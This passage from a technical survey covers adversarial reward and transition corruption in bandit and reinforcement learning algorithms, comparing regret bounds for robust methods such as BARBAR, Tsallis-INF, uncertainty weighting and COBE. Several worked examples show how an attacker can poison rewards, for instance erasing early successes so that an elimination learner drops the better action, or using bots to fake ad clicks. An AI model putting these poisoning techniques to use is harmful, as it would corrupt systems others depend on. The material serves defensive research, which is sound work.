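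Robustness against one target also doesn't imply robustness against others. In Wang and colleagues' example, no cheap attack can make LinUCB settle on $x_1$, which earns 1 when the best action earns 3. But a cheap attack can promote $x_3$, which also earns 1. The attacker reports rewards computed with the weights (−0.5, 0.25), which leaves $x_3$ at 1 and lowers $x_1$ to 0.25 and $x_2$ to 0. All these rewards are non-negative, so a lower limit of zero wouldn't prevent the attack. An attacker who only wants the learner to lose 2 per round can therefore succeed by promoting $x_3$, even though one who needs to promote $x_1$ would fail.

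An attacker with a specific aim may also accept more than one target policy. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend their program to a set of acceptable policies, provided all of them visit the same states. An attacker who can't reach the exact target can then look for a close substitute. If the policies visit different states, the attacker has to solve the program separately for each one.

An attack also counts as successful only if the learner takes the target action in every state that the target policy visits, in all but a vanishing share of episodes. An attack that fails in just one of these states doesn't qualify, and neither does one that makes a delivery robot follow the wrong route in only half of all episodes. The theorem doesn't rule out weaker attacks like these that need little poisoning.

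A defender who wants protection from every harmful policy would have to run the program for each one. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are about 95 trillion deterministic policies, even counting only those that don't change from step to step. The test is more practical when a designer fears one particular outcome, such as a robot entering a room full of people, though many policies may lead to that outcome.

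## How much performance can a bandit learner keep when total corruption is limited?

Against a weak adversary, a bandit learner can limit its regret to roughly what it would be without corruption, plus an amount proportional to the corruption level C, even without knowing C. No learner can avoid a loss of order C, measured on true rewards. In an ordinary bandit, this protection has to come from the learning algorithm because the reward structure provides hardly any.

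### Why a few early rounds can decide the outcome

Active arm elimination is a standard method closely related to UCB. The learner tries all remaining actions in turn and keeps an interval of about $\pm\sqrt{\ln T/n}$ around each action's observed average after $n$ tries. When two intervals no longer overlap, the learner permanently drops the lower action. Without corruption, the true means almost certainly lie inside their intervals, so the learner drops only inferior actions, each after roughly $\log T/\Delta^2$ tries.

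Suppose an elimination learner chooses between two actions with mean rewards of 0.7 and 0.5 over a million rounds. An attacker erases every success of the better action, so its observed average is 0 while the other's is 0.5. The confidence intervals separate after 221 tries of each action, by which time the attacker has erased about 155 successes. The learner then drops the better action and loses about 200,000 in reward over the rest of the run. Unlike UCB, which occasionally retries a rejected action, elimination never does, even after the attack ends. Because the learner alternates between the actions in a fixed order, a weak adversary can carry out this attack as easily as a strong one.

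If the learner knows C, the remedy is simple. Total corruption of C can move the average of n observations by at most C/n, so Lykouris and colleagues widen the interval to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{n}} + \frac{C}{n}.$$

With C = 155, the extra width after 221 tries is 0.70, exactly the amount by which the attacker lowered the average, so the learner keeps the better action. After on the order of C/Δ tries of an action with gap Δ, the extra width falls well below Δ. Each try adds a loss of Δ, so the corruption adds a loss of order C per action. The extra width also protects against a strong adversary, because only changes to rewards the learner observes can affect its averages.

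But the wide intervals increase the learner's loss even when nobody attacks it. In the example, preparing for C = 1,000 raises how often the learner tries the worse action in a clean run from about 1,400 times to 14,500, and the loss from 280 to 2,900.

### Running fast and slow copies in parallel

To avoid this, Lykouris and colleagues run a slow copy and a fast copy of the elimination algorithm. In each round, the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise, and each copy learns only from its own rounds.

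Let $c_t$ be the largest change the attacker makes in round t, so that these changes add up to at most C. A weak adversary has to fix its changes before the learner draws a copy. The slow copy therefore receives each change with probability 1/C, and the expected total that reaches it is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{C}\, c_t \;\le\; \frac{C}{C} = 1.$$

With C = 100 and a million rounds, the slow copy handles about 10,000 rounds and receives on average one of the 100 units of corruption. It can receive more by chance, but Lykouris and colleagues prove that the amount stays below ln(1/δ) + 3 with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.01, this bound is 7.6. The slow copy's intervals therefore need an extra width of order (log T)/n instead of C/n.

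The fast copy has ordinary intervals, so it may drop the best action. To correct such errors, the fast copy also drops every action that the slow copy drops. If the fast copy has no actions left, the learner takes one that the slow copy has kept. The fast copy's error therefore lasts only until the slow copy rules out the inferior action.

That can take a long time. In the example with C = 100, the slow copy needs about 1,650 tries of each action. That is 3,300 rounds of its own, which takes about 330,000 rounds overall. The fast copy may lose 0.2 in each of those 330,000 rounds, for a total of 66,000. A learner that knows C is 100 and widens its intervals to match would lose less than 1,000. The two copies are therefore useful mainly as a step towards the case where nobody knows C.

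In that case, Lykouris and colleagues use about log₂ T copies, which they call layers. The learner chooses layer ℓ with probability $2^{-\ell}$, and when a layer drops an action, all faster layers drop it as well. A million rounds require 20 layers. If C turns out to be 100, layer 7 has a probability of 1/128 and receives less than one unit of corruption on average, and so do all slower layers. The learner never has to find out which layer this is. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is at most of order

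$$\sum_{a \ne a^*} \frac{K C \log(KT/\delta) + \log T}{\Delta(a)}\;\log\!\left(\frac{KT}{\delta}\right).$$

The bound is smaller if the attacker concentrates on a few inferior actions. The term for action a can use the larger of a's corruption and the best action's corruption instead of C. Faking clicks on one poor ad therefore affects only that ad's term, whereas suppressing clicks on the best ad affects every term.

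The layers don't protect the learner against a strong adversary. Suppose the fast layers have dropped the shoe ad but a slower layer still tries it. Whenever the platform shows the ad, the adversary can infer that a slower layer is in use and save all its corruption for those rounds.

### From a multiplier to an added term

In the layered bound, C multiplies the whole clean regret. Gupta and colleagues made C an added term instead with an algorithm called BARBAR, which works in epochs of rapidly increasing length. In each epoch, it estimates every action's gap using only data from the preceding epoch. It then takes actions in random order, trying each one a number of times inversely proportional to the square of its estimated gap. Actions that look bad get fewer tries but are never dropped for good, so a false estimate can be corrected one epoch later.

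The random order spreads the corruption evenly. Suppose the attacker spends $C_m$ in an epoch of $N_m$ rounds, and the learner tries action i in $n_i$ of them. On average, a share $n_i/N_m$ of the corruption reaches that action's observations, which moves its estimated mean by at most about

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\cdot\frac{n_i}{N_m}\cdot C_m = \frac{C_m}{N_m}.$$

A rarely tried action is thus no easier to distort than a frequently tried one. An error of this size can seriously mislead the learner only about actions whose gaps are of a similar size or smaller. At worst, the learner takes such an action about $N_m$ times in the next epoch and loses about $C_m/N_m$ each time, for a loss of about $C_m$. Summed over all epochs, the loss is about $C$ for each action and $KC$ for all $K$ actions.

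The table compares the two bounds for the actions with means of 0.7 and 0.5 over a million rounds, with δ = 0.01 and all constants set to 1. The learner can't lose more than 200,000, so a larger bound gives no guarantee.

| Corruption level C | Layered elimination | BARBAR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,320 | 550 |
| 10 | 37,900 | 570 |
| 100 | 367,000 | 750 |
| 1,000 | 3,650,000 | 2,550 |
| 10,000 | 36,500,000 | 20,500 |

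The constants in Gupta and colleagues' proof are much larger. With them, the first epoch alone lasts about 21,000 rounds, in which the learner takes both actions equally often and loses about 2,100 in reward. The table shows how the bounds grow with C, but its values are not estimates of actual losses.

The factor K in BARBAR's bound reflects losses the algorithm can actually incur. Suppose the best action always earns 1 and the other K − 1 earn nothing. An attacker uses total corruption C to erase all the best action's rewards during one late epoch. All actions now look equally good, so in the next epoch the learner tries each of them on the order of C times and loses about (K − 1)C. Gupta and colleagues could remove the factor under extra assumptions, such as when the learner knows C or the smallest gap, but left the general case open.

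Tsallis-INF, an algorithm that Zimmert and Seldin published in 2021, settles it for expected regret. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) lists its bound as

$$C + \sum_{i \ne i^*} \frac{\log T}{\Delta_i},$$

with no factor K and only one logarithm. The same paper covers learners that can update only M times, such as a platform that retrains every night. In its bound for them, the corruption term is $C\,T^{1/(M+3)}$, and the main clean term is $M\,T^{4/(M+3)}$ times the sum above. With 30 updates in a million page views, this multiplies C by only about 1.5 but the clean regret by about 160, ignoring constants. Infrequent updates are therefore expensive mostly because they slow down ordinary learning.

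*Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) proves a bound of order log T + C for SAMBA, an algorithm that gradually shifts probability towards actions that earn more. The best earlier bound for comparably simple algorithms was of order log² T + C.

Removing the second logarithm may be impossible if the guarantee has to hold in nearly every run. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) studies a seller learning what price to charge. It proves that no algorithm that doesn't know C can guarantee, with probability at least 1 − 1/T, regret of order C plus a term that grows more slowly than log² T. This holds even if the attacker fixes all its changes in advance. Pricing differs from an ordinary bandit problem, but BARBAR's bound also contains log² T at this level of confidence, so the extra logarithm may not be due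 to a weakness in BARBAR's proof.

### Why a loss of order C is unavoidable

Lykouris and colleagues show that any bound on true rewards must include a term of order C. Suppose one of two actions always earns 1 and the other always earns 0. In the first C rounds, the attacker reports 0 for both, which uses 1 unit of corruption per round. The learner cannot tell which action is better during these rounds, even if it knows C. It therefore loses at least C/2 on average for one of the two possible assignments of rewards, however it divides the rounds between the actions.

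A strong adversary can cause more damage with the same total corruption, because it corrupts rewards only when the learner tries the best action. With K actions and a total corruption of C, it can make the best action look worthless for C tries. The learner doesn't know which action this is, so it may have to try almost every action C times, for a total loss of order KC. Tsallis-INF can avoid the factor K only because the weak adversary has to corrupt the best action's reward in every round, whether or not the learner tries it.

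### Smaller bounds on observed rewards

On observed rewards, the loss can grow as slowly as √C. Zimmert and Seldin proved that the expected observed regret of Tsallis-INF is at most of order

$$\sum_{i \ne i^*} \frac{\log T}{\Delta_i} + \sqrt{C \sum_{i \ne i^*} \frac{\log T}{\Delta_i}}.$$

In the example with two actions and C = 10,000, that is about 900, ignoring constants. In terms of true rewards, the guarantee is again of order C, or 10,000.

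Ito uses Zimmert and Seldin's technique to derive the square root for prediction with expert advice. Let R be the expected observed regret and x the expected number of rounds in which the learner doesn't choose the best option. Many algorithms satisfy $R \le \sqrt{A x}$, where A is of order log N for N options. Each wrong choice costs at least Δ on the true rewards, and corruption can hide only about C of the total, hence $R \ge \Delta x - C$. Solving the second inequality for x and substituting it into the first gives

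$$R^2 \le \frac{A\,(R + C)}{\Delta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R \le \frac{A}{\Delta} + \sqrt{\frac{AC}{\Delta}}.$$

Ito also proved that no bandit algorithm can do much better. For N actions with a gap of Δ, some environment forces an observed regret of at least order $N/\Delta + \sqrt{CN/\Delta}$ if T is large enough. This lower bound matches the guarantee for Tsallis-INF up to a factor of log T. The attacker in the proof shrinks the gap until the learner can barely detect it, without reversing the order of the actions.

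With four actions, a gap of 0.2 and C = 1,000, the attack shrinks the gap to about 0.028 for 5,000 rounds. A learner that chooses at random during those rounds loses about 106 on the observed rewards but 750 on the true ones. The loss is therefore of order √C on the observed rewards and of order C on the true ones.

Lykouris and colleagues prove a lower bound of order C that also concerns observed rewards. It does not contradict the √C bounds because it covers only algorithms whose clean regret is at most a constant times log T/Δ on every bandit with two actions. For any such algorithm and any chosen range between two powers of T, such as $T^{0.2}$ to $T^{0.3}$, some attack with a corruption level C in that range causes an observed regret of at least order C with constant probability.

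The proof uses the fact that such an algorithm rarely tries an action that looks worse, so some long stretch of rounds must contain only a few such tries. The attacker corrupts all rewards before this stretch to make the better action look worse, and the learner then collects too little data on that action to notice its mistake.

The theorem concerns the regret of individual runs and allows a large loss in some runs and a gain in others. Zimmert and Seldin bound an average in which gains offset losses, so both results can be true. A slightly weaker version of the theorem covers algorithms with clean regret of order $\log^{1+\alpha} T/\Delta$ for α < 1. Neither version applies to algorithms with clean regret of order log² T, and neither shows that every algorithm must lose an amount of order C on observed rewards. On true rewards, the argument with two indistinguishable actions applies to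 every algorithm.

### Giving less weight to uncertain observations

In a linear bandit, one false reward affects the estimates for all actions with similar features. Bogunovic and co-authors (2021) limited this effect for a fixed, finite set of K actions. Their algorithm, Robust Phase Elimination, repeats a well-spread selection of actions often enough that no single observation has much influence. With d features and known C, its regret is at most of order $\sqrt{dT\log K} + d^{3/2}C$. If C is unknown, the bound has an additional C² term.

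This method needs the same actions to stay available. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) points out that a platform whose ads and visitors keep changing can't repeat a selection or permanently drop an ad. That paper's algorithm handles changing actions without knowing C, but He and colleagues give its regret bound as order $dC^2\sqrt{T}$. With d = 5, C = 10 and a million rounds, that expression equals 500,000.

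He and colleagues brought the loss down to order $d\sqrt{T} + dC$ by giving less weight to observations about unfamiliar actions. Their algorithm extends OFUL, which is essentially the same method as LinUCB. Write b for the learner's uncertainty about an action, on which the exploration bonus is based. If every action has its own feature, b is about $1/\sqrt{N}$ after N observations of the action. He and colleagues multiply each new observation's influence on the fit by

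$$w = \min\left(1, \frac{\alpha}{b}\right), \qquad \alpha \approx \frac{\sqrt d}{C}.$$

With d = 4 and C = 100, α is 0.02. When the learner tries an action for the first time, with b = 1, the observation gets a weight of 0.02. The weight rises to 0.2 once the weighted number of observations reaches 100, and to 1 at 2,500. The low early weights weaken the attack on elimination, in which the attacker corrupts the first few observations because they have the most influence.

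The weights also explain why C no longer multiplies $\sqrt{T}$. Measured relative to the learner's own uncertainty, a change of size c in one reward moves the fitted formula by at most c times b. Since b can be of order 1, total corruption of C can move the fit by order C. The learner must then add C to its safety margin in every round, which costs it order $C\sqrt{dT}$ over the run. With the weights, each change moves the fit by at most

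$$c\,w\,b \le \alpha c,$$

so all corruption together moves it by at most $\alpha C = \sqrt d$. Ordinary noise moves the fit by about the same amount, so the learner only has to double its usual margin.

The dC term arises because low weights slow down learning. In a round with w < 1, the uncertainty b equals $w b^2/\alpha$. The sum of $w b^2$ over all rounds is at most of order d, up to logarithms, because each observation reduces later uncertainty. The uncertainties in the low-weight rounds therefore add up to at most order d/α, and multiplying by the margin of $\sqrt d$ gives $d^{3/2}/\alpha = dC$. With d = 5, C = 100 and a million rounds, the complete bound is about 5,500, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with about 505,000 if the term were $dC\sqrt T$ instead of dC.

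This result holds against a strong adversary whose total corruption is C, and it is nearly the best possible. Bogunovic and co-authors proved that, in some environment, even a learner that knows C has regret of at least order dC with probability one half. If C = 0, all the weights equal 1 and the algorithm is ordinary OFUL.

*Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022) later extended uncertainty weighting beyond linear rewards, obtaining regret of order √T plus the total corruption for general families of reward functions. Earlier work on corruption with heavy-tailed noise assumed that the noise has finite variance. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) drops this assumption in the linear model.

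### What an unknown C changes

The learner needs a value for C to calculate the weights. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) confirms for a wider class of models that an upper bound on C is enough, although a high value can increase the regret bound. An underestimate is dangerous because a strong adversary can exploit the trade-off between clean regret and tolerated corruption.

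Against a weak adversary, the learner doesn't need an estimate of C. COBE, a method by Wei and co-authors (2022), runs several learners that assume different values of C and randomly picks one of them in each round. Combined with He and colleagues' algorithm, it keeps the same bound, except that the corruption level replaces the attack cost. Like the layers of Lykouris and colleagues, COBE works only if the attacker fixes its changes before the random pick.

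If the available actions come from a fixed probability distribution, the learner can also treat the problem as a linear bandit with fixed actions. *Contexts can be Cheap* (2022) uses this idea to prove a bound of order $d\sqrt T + d^{3/2}C$ for unknown C. Any better algorithm for fixed actions would improve this bound.

The strongest recent result concerns a harder problem, in which an adversary also chooses new true reward weights every round. Di and Gu prove that a learner that knows C can limit its regret to order $\sqrt{dT\log K} + dC$ for K actions, even against a strong adversary. For general sets of actions, their bound is $d\sqrt T + dC$. The previous best, from Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, was $\sqrt{d^3T} + dC$. With 25 features and a million rounds, the first term is 25,000 in the new bound and 125,000 in the old one. Up to logarithmic factors, strong corruption therefore adds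 no more regret than it would if the true weights stayed the same.

### When a fixed share of rewards is false

All these bounds become useless if C grows in proportion to T. A learner may still succeed when a fixed share of the rewards is false, if the gaps are large enough. *CRIMED* determines exactly how large the gaps must be when rewards are normally distributed with a known standard deviation. In each round, the learner observes the true reward with probability 1 − ε and an arbitrary number with probability ε. The corrupted rounds are random, so the attacker can't pick the most damaging ones.

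An average is useless here, because one enormous number can move it anywhere, so the algorithm uses the median. If all false numbers are very high, the observed median is no longer the midpoint of the genuine rewards. It moves up to the point below which a share $1/(2(1-\varepsilon))$ of them lie. For ε = 0.1 that share is 55.6 per cent, and the median rises by 0.14 standard deviations. The attacker can raise the median of the worse action and lower that of the better one by the same amount, so it can hide any gap up to

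$$\Delta_{\min} = 2\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\right)$$

standard deviations, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of a normal distribution into the corresponding number of standard deviations from the mean.

| Share of false rewards | Largest gap the attacker can hide, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.64 |
| 40% | 1.93 |

The limit applies to every algorithm, whether or not it uses medians. If the gap between the two actions is no larger than this, the attacker can choose false rewards that give both actions exactly the same distribution of observed rewards. Any learner then loses at least half the gap per round on average in one of two environments, however much data it collects.

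If all gaps exceed the limit, the number of times the CRIMED algorithm tries each inferior action grows only with log T. As T grows, this number approaches the lowest that any consistently good algorithm can achieve, for every ε below one half. However, CRIMED has to know ε. Without an upper limit on the share of false rewards, nobody can construct a valid confidence interval for a true mean.

Clicks can't take extreme values, so averages remain usable. Gupta and colleagues note that if an attacker corrupts each round with probability η, it can move every mean by at most η. The learner may then confuse actions whose means differ by about η and lose about that much per round. Over T rounds, this adds regret of order ηT to the usual regret without corruption. With one false record in 100 and a million page views, the added loss is about 10,000 clicks.

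For the shoe and hotel ads, with click rates of 0.06 and 0.04, the platform can tolerate corruption of up to about 2 per cent of the records. If bots replace 1 per cent of the records, suppressing clicks on the shoe ad and faking them on the hotel ad, the observed rates are 0.0594 and 0.0496, and the platform can still identify the better ad. At 2 per cent, the observed rates are 0.0588 and 0.0592, so the hotel ad looks better however many page views the platform collects.

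## What changes when actions affect later states?

When actions affect later states, a false reward in one state also distorts the learner's choices in every earlier state that leads there. To estimate the value of action a in state s at step h of an episode, the learner adds the reward it has observed to the estimated value of the states that may follow:

$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,\hat V_{h+1}(s').$$

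If an attacker lowers the estimated value of a state s′ by c, the estimate for action a falls by c times the probability that a leads to s′. The error then carries back through each earlier step to the start of the episode.

Suppose one ad on the ad platform's first page leads visitors to page B, where the best ad earns 0.8 clicks per visit, and another leads them to page C, where the best ad earns 0.5. Bots suppress clicks on page B until it appears to earn 0.3. The platform then switches ads on the first page, although the bots never interfered with clicks there, and visitors stop reaching page B. To discover the error, the platform needs genuine clicks from page B, which it can get only by showing the first-page ad that now looks worse. If page B came ten steps into the visit, the platform might have to make ten such choices in a row.

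Trying actions at random takes far too long. A learner that picks at random between two actions completes a particular sequence of ten in 1 of 1,024 episodes, and a sequence of twenty in about one in a million. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019) proved in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* that naive elimination, which tries all remaining actions equally often, can therefore have regret that grows exponentially with episode length. Standard learners avoid this by adding a bonus for uncertainty to their value estimates. The bonus carries back to the values of earlier states as a reward would, so the learner heads for states it has little data on. However, UCB uses the same principle, and attackers can take control of it with only small total changes to its rewards. A robust learner has to direct its exploration as well as these learners do while relying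 less on its early data.

### If the attacker can change only rewards

An attacker may also change where actions lead. For instance, a hacked map can send a self-driving car down the wrong road. Most of the results below allow for both false transitions and false rewards. They therefore cover pure reward poisoning, but their bounds are often looser than necessary for that case.

If the adversary leaves the transitions unaltered, learners designed for arbitrary adversarial rewards already have observed regret of order $\sqrt T$ over T episodes in tabular problems, where the states and actions are few enough to list in a table. As with Exp3, converting this to true rewards adds at most 2C, where C is the sum over episodes of the largest change to any policy's expected total reward. Jin, Huang and Luo (2021) improved the $\sqrt T$ term for problems with large gaps between the actions in each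 state. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) lists that improved guarantee as min(G, $\sqrt T$) + C, where G depends on the gaps. Against a weak adversary that alters only rewards, the corruption term therefore grows no faster with C than it does in a bandit.

These learners need genuine transitions because they divide each observed reward by the estimated probability of reaching that state and taking that action, and false transitions make that estimate wrong. Tian and co-authors proved in 2021 that if an attacker can replace the transitions in every episode, low regret can be impossible even with unlimited computing power.

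*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves a bound of order $U + \sqrt{UC}$, plus a smaller term without C, for a learner that starts without knowing the transitions. With S states, A actions and a smallest gap of Δ,

$$U = \frac{H^2 S^4 A \log^2 T}{\Delta}.$$

The square root has the same form as the bound for Tsallis-INF on observed rewards. It couldn't hold on true rewards for every attack, because a bandit is a special case of this setting and a loss of order C is unavoidable there. The factor $S^4$ also makes U very large. For ten states, two actions, five steps and a gap of 0.1, U is about 950 million over a million episodes, ignoring constants, while the learner can lose at most 5 million.

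### Three bounds for tabular problems

Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues proved the first guarantee that allows for both false rewards and false transitions. Up to logarithms and powers of H, and with T now counting single steps, their regret bound against a weak adversary is

$$(C+1)\left(\min\{\sqrt{SAT},\,G\} + SA(C+S)\right).$$

The learner doesn't need to know C, which here is the number of corrupted episodes. An episode with a single false reward adds as much to C as an episode in which everything is false.

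The algorithm adapts the layers from the bandit version, in which slow learners correct fast ones. A learner that controls only some steps of an episode may never reach the states it needs to check, so the algorithm schedules which learner acts when. Each learner uses estimates from the combined data as well as its own. It favours the actions with the highest optimistic value among those it hasn't ruled out, so that it can reach distant states.

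*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) gives a guarantee in which corruption no longer multiplies $\sqrt T$. Its algorithm treats each policy as one action and applies BARBAR's method of trying an action less often the worse it looks, but never dropping it for good. With ten states, two actions and five steps, there are $2^{50}$ policies, or about a million billion. The algorithm doesn't have to try them all, because a recorded step is useful for every policy that would have taken the same action in that state. It joins recorded steps into simulated episodes for policies it never followed.

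To estimate every policy's value to within ε, the learner needs a number of episodes proportional to log(N)/ε², where N is the number of policies and log(N) is about 35 here. A total corruption of C over at least 1/ε² episodes shifts the estimates by roughly Cε². With ε = 0.01 and C = 50, the shift is 0.005, half the allowed error.

Chen and colleagues measure the total change to rewards, $C^r$, separately from the total change to transition probabilities, $C^p$. Against a weak adversary, their regret bound is of order

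$$\sqrt T + (1 + C^p)(C^p + C^r).$$

If the attacker corrupts rewards by a total of 400 and leaves transitions alone, the corruption term is 400. If it corrupts each by 200, the term is 80,400. The squared term in the bound therefore comes entirely from false transitions.

Against a strong adversary, the regret bound is $\sqrt T + (C^p + C^r)^2$, so reward corruption is squared even if the transitions are uncorrupted. Wei and colleagues note that a squared term is unavoidable in linear bandits when the attacker sees the action first. When $C^p + C^r = \sqrt T$, the squared term reaches $T$ and the bound no longer guarantees sublinear regret. This agrees with the two-environment theorem of He and colleagues, which shows that corruption of order $\sqrt T$ is enough to defeat a learner whose regret without corruption is of order $\sqrt T$.

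Wei and colleagues reduced the corruption term to C against a weak adversary, for both kinds of corruption and without needing to know C. The table compares the three results over a million episodes, with a maximum loss of 1 per episode. It leaves out constants, logarithms and factors of S, A and H.

| Corruption level C | Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues: $(1+C)\sqrt T + C^2$ | Chen and colleagues: $\sqrt T + C^2$ | Wei and colleagues: $\sqrt T + C$ |
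|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,100 | 1,100 | 1,010 |
| 100 | 111,000 | 11,000 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 2,001,000 | 1,001,000 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 110,001,000 | 100,001,000 | 11,000 |

The first two bounds give no guarantee once C reaches about 1,000. The omitted factors also matter, because in the tabular version of the third bound, C is multiplied by SA. With 20 states and five actions, corruption of 1,000 adds 100,000 to the bound.

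### Running learners with different assumptions about C

COBE, the method by Wei and colleagues mentioned in the bandit section, starts from a learner that already tolerates a known amount of corruption. It runs several copies of that learner, each assuming a different value of C, and discards an assumption when the results contradict it. The details of the method explain why it adds so little regret.

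The smallest amount of corruption that any copy assumes is of order $\sqrt T$, because the regret bound already contains $\sqrt T$ and tolerating that much corruption doesn't worsen it. For a million episodes, the copies might assume 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and so on. Before each episode, COBE picks one copy at random, with a lower probability for copies that assume more corruption. That copy chooses the policy for the whole episode and learns from the result.

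| Assumed limit on C | Probability of running | Corruption that reaches the copy on average, if C equals the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | about 1/2 | 512 |
| 2,048 | 1/4 | 512 |
| 4,096 | 1/8 | 512 |
| 8,192 | 1/16 | 512 |

As with the layers in a bandit, each copy receives only its share of a weak adversary's changes. Every copy can therefore be built to tolerate roughly the same amount of corruption, plus an allowance for chance. The copy that assumes 8,192 is safer than the first because it runs less often and so receives less of the corruption, not because it is more cautious in its own episodes.

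COBE then compares the copies by dividing each one's total observed reward by its probability of running, which estimates what it would have earned had it run in every episode. Suppose that after 100,000 episodes the first copy has earned 25,000 in its half of them, which scales up to 50,000. The second has earned 17,500 in its quarter, which scales up to 70,000. If the first copy's assumption were correct, its regret in its own episodes would in theory be at most, say, 2,000, or 4,000 after scaling. No policy could then have earned much more than 54,000 over all the episodes. But the second copy would have earned at least 65,000, even allowing a margin of 5,000 for chance and corruption, so the first copy's assumption must be false. The actual test uses larger margins, so detection would take longer.

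If the test finds such a contradiction between any two copies, COBE discards the assumption with the smallest limit and restarts with new copies for the remaining assumptions. This is safe even if a different copy failed, because corruption that exceeds a larger limit also exceeds the smallest. With high probability, COBE never discards a true assumption. A copy with a false assumption may stay if it earns enough reward, in which case it does little harm.

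At least one copy always has a correct assumption, and its guarantee ensures that its scaled earnings stay high. The test triggers a restart when the other copies fall too far behind it, which limits the loss before each restart. The smallest assumption doubles with each restart, so a million episodes allow only about ten restarts. The total regret is of order $\sqrt T + C$. Like the guarantee for the layers, this one doesn't hold against a strong adversary.

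### Using the gap between policies

If the best policy outperforms every other by at least Δ per episode, Wei and colleagues replace $\sqrt T$ with the smaller of 1/Δ and $\sqrt T$. COBE can't achieve this alone, because comparing the copies adds too much regret. But it helps identify the best policy, because a copy with a correct assumption soon follows that policy most of the time.

The extended algorithm, G-COBE, first runs the copies and picks as its candidate the policy that the least cautious copy used most often. It then mostly follows the candidate, but occasionally runs a robust learner that may use any other policy. If the candidate's lead turns out larger or smaller than estimated, G-COBE adjusts its estimate by a factor of 1.25 and tests again. If the lead becomes too small, it runs the copies again, assuming a larger C. Once the assumed C reaches order $\sqrt T$, it runs ordinary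 COBE for the remaining episodes.

The gap Δ between whole policies can be tiny even when individual choices differ clearly. Suppose the best policy visits some state in only 1 of 1,000 episodes, and the second-best action there loses 0.1. A policy that differs only in that choice loses 0.0001 per episode, so 1/Δ is at least 10,000. For a million episodes, $\sqrt T$ is only 1,000, so the extension brings no benefit. If two policies tie for best, Δ is zero. The quantity G that Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues use is never larger than 1/Δ, but Wei and colleagues leave open whether a learner can achieve min(G, $\sqrt T$) + C when transitions may be false too.

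### Too many states to list

With very many states, a learner has to estimate values from features, so corruption in familiar situations can mislead it in situations that look quite different. Wei and colleagues give an example with a single feature, where an action with feature x earns x times an unknown weight whose true value is 1. In the first C rounds, the learner chooses between features −1 and 1, and the attacker reports rewards as if the weight were −1. After that, the learner chooses between −ε and ε, and all rewards are genuine.

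A false reward with feature 1 counts as much in an ordinary least-squares fit as 1/ε² genuine rewards with feature ε. After C corrupted rounds, the estimated weight therefore stays negative for about C/ε² further rounds, and the learner loses 2ε in each. Widening the confidence interval doesn't help, because it raises the optimistic value of both actions equally. With 100 corrupted rounds, ε = 0.01 and a million rounds in total, the learner chooses the wrong action in almost every round and loses about 20,000. In general, the loss over T rounds is of order $\sqrt{CT}$.

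Uncertainty weighting, the method of He and colleagues, prevents most of this loss. Each false reward changes the true one by 2, for a total of 200. If the learner sets its weights for that total, the 100 false observations together have about half the weight of one full-weight observation. The estimate then turns positive after roughly 8,300 further rounds, and the learner loses about 170 over those rounds instead of 20,000. This calculation assumes the standard regularisation strength of 1.

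*Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* also applies the weights to episodic problems with states. The learner works backwards from the last step of an episode. At each step it fits a function to the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state. A false reward changes that sum directly, and a false transition changes it by substituting the value of a different next state, so the same weights protect against both. The learner favors exploring the state-action pairs whose data it gives the least weight.

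The method covers nonlinear functions with a low eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest sequence of state-action pairs in which each value can still come as a surprise after the learner has seen all the earlier ones. For linear functions of d features it is about d, and for quadratic ones it is of order d². In the linear case, the regret bound is of order

$$H d^{3/2}\sqrt T + H d\,C,$$

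even against a strong adversary, provided the learner knows C. With five features, ten steps, C = 1,000 and a million episodes, each worth at most 1, that comes to about 160,000. Wei and colleagues had obtained $\sqrt T + C$ for linear problems without knowledge of C, but with factors of $Hd^{4.5}$ and $Hd^4$. In the same example their bound is about 20 million, which guarantees nothing.

As in a bandit, a designer who doesn't know C can either set a tolerance in advance or, against a weak adversary, use COBE.

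An inaccurate model has the same effect on these bounds as an attacker. If the best linear fit to the true values at each step is off by 0.001, the error adds up to C = 1,000 over a million episodes. In the example, this would add 50,000 to the bound even though nobody interfered with the rewards. A tolerance set only for the expected attack is therefore too low.

Without the weights, a learner can use simpler regression software but has a weaker guarantee. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) covers contextual bandits, where the learner sees a situation before each choice but its actions don't affect later situations. For a set F of candidate reward functions and a complexity measure D, the regret is of order $\sqrt{TD(C + \log|F|)}$ if the attacker chooses in advance at most C rounds to corrupt. With T = 1,000,000 rounds, D = 1 and C = 100, this is at least 10,000, compared with 1,100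 for $\sqrt T + C$.

### Why long episodes can multiply the loss

Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, studied learners that estimate the transition probabilities themselves and plan with them. The rewards are known and only the transitions are false, so their theorems are not about reward poisoning as such. In the linear case, their algorithm's corruption term is of order HdC against a strong adversary. They also constructed a problem in which every learner, even one that knows C, has expected regret of at least

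$$\frac{(H-2)(d-1)\,C}{64}.$$

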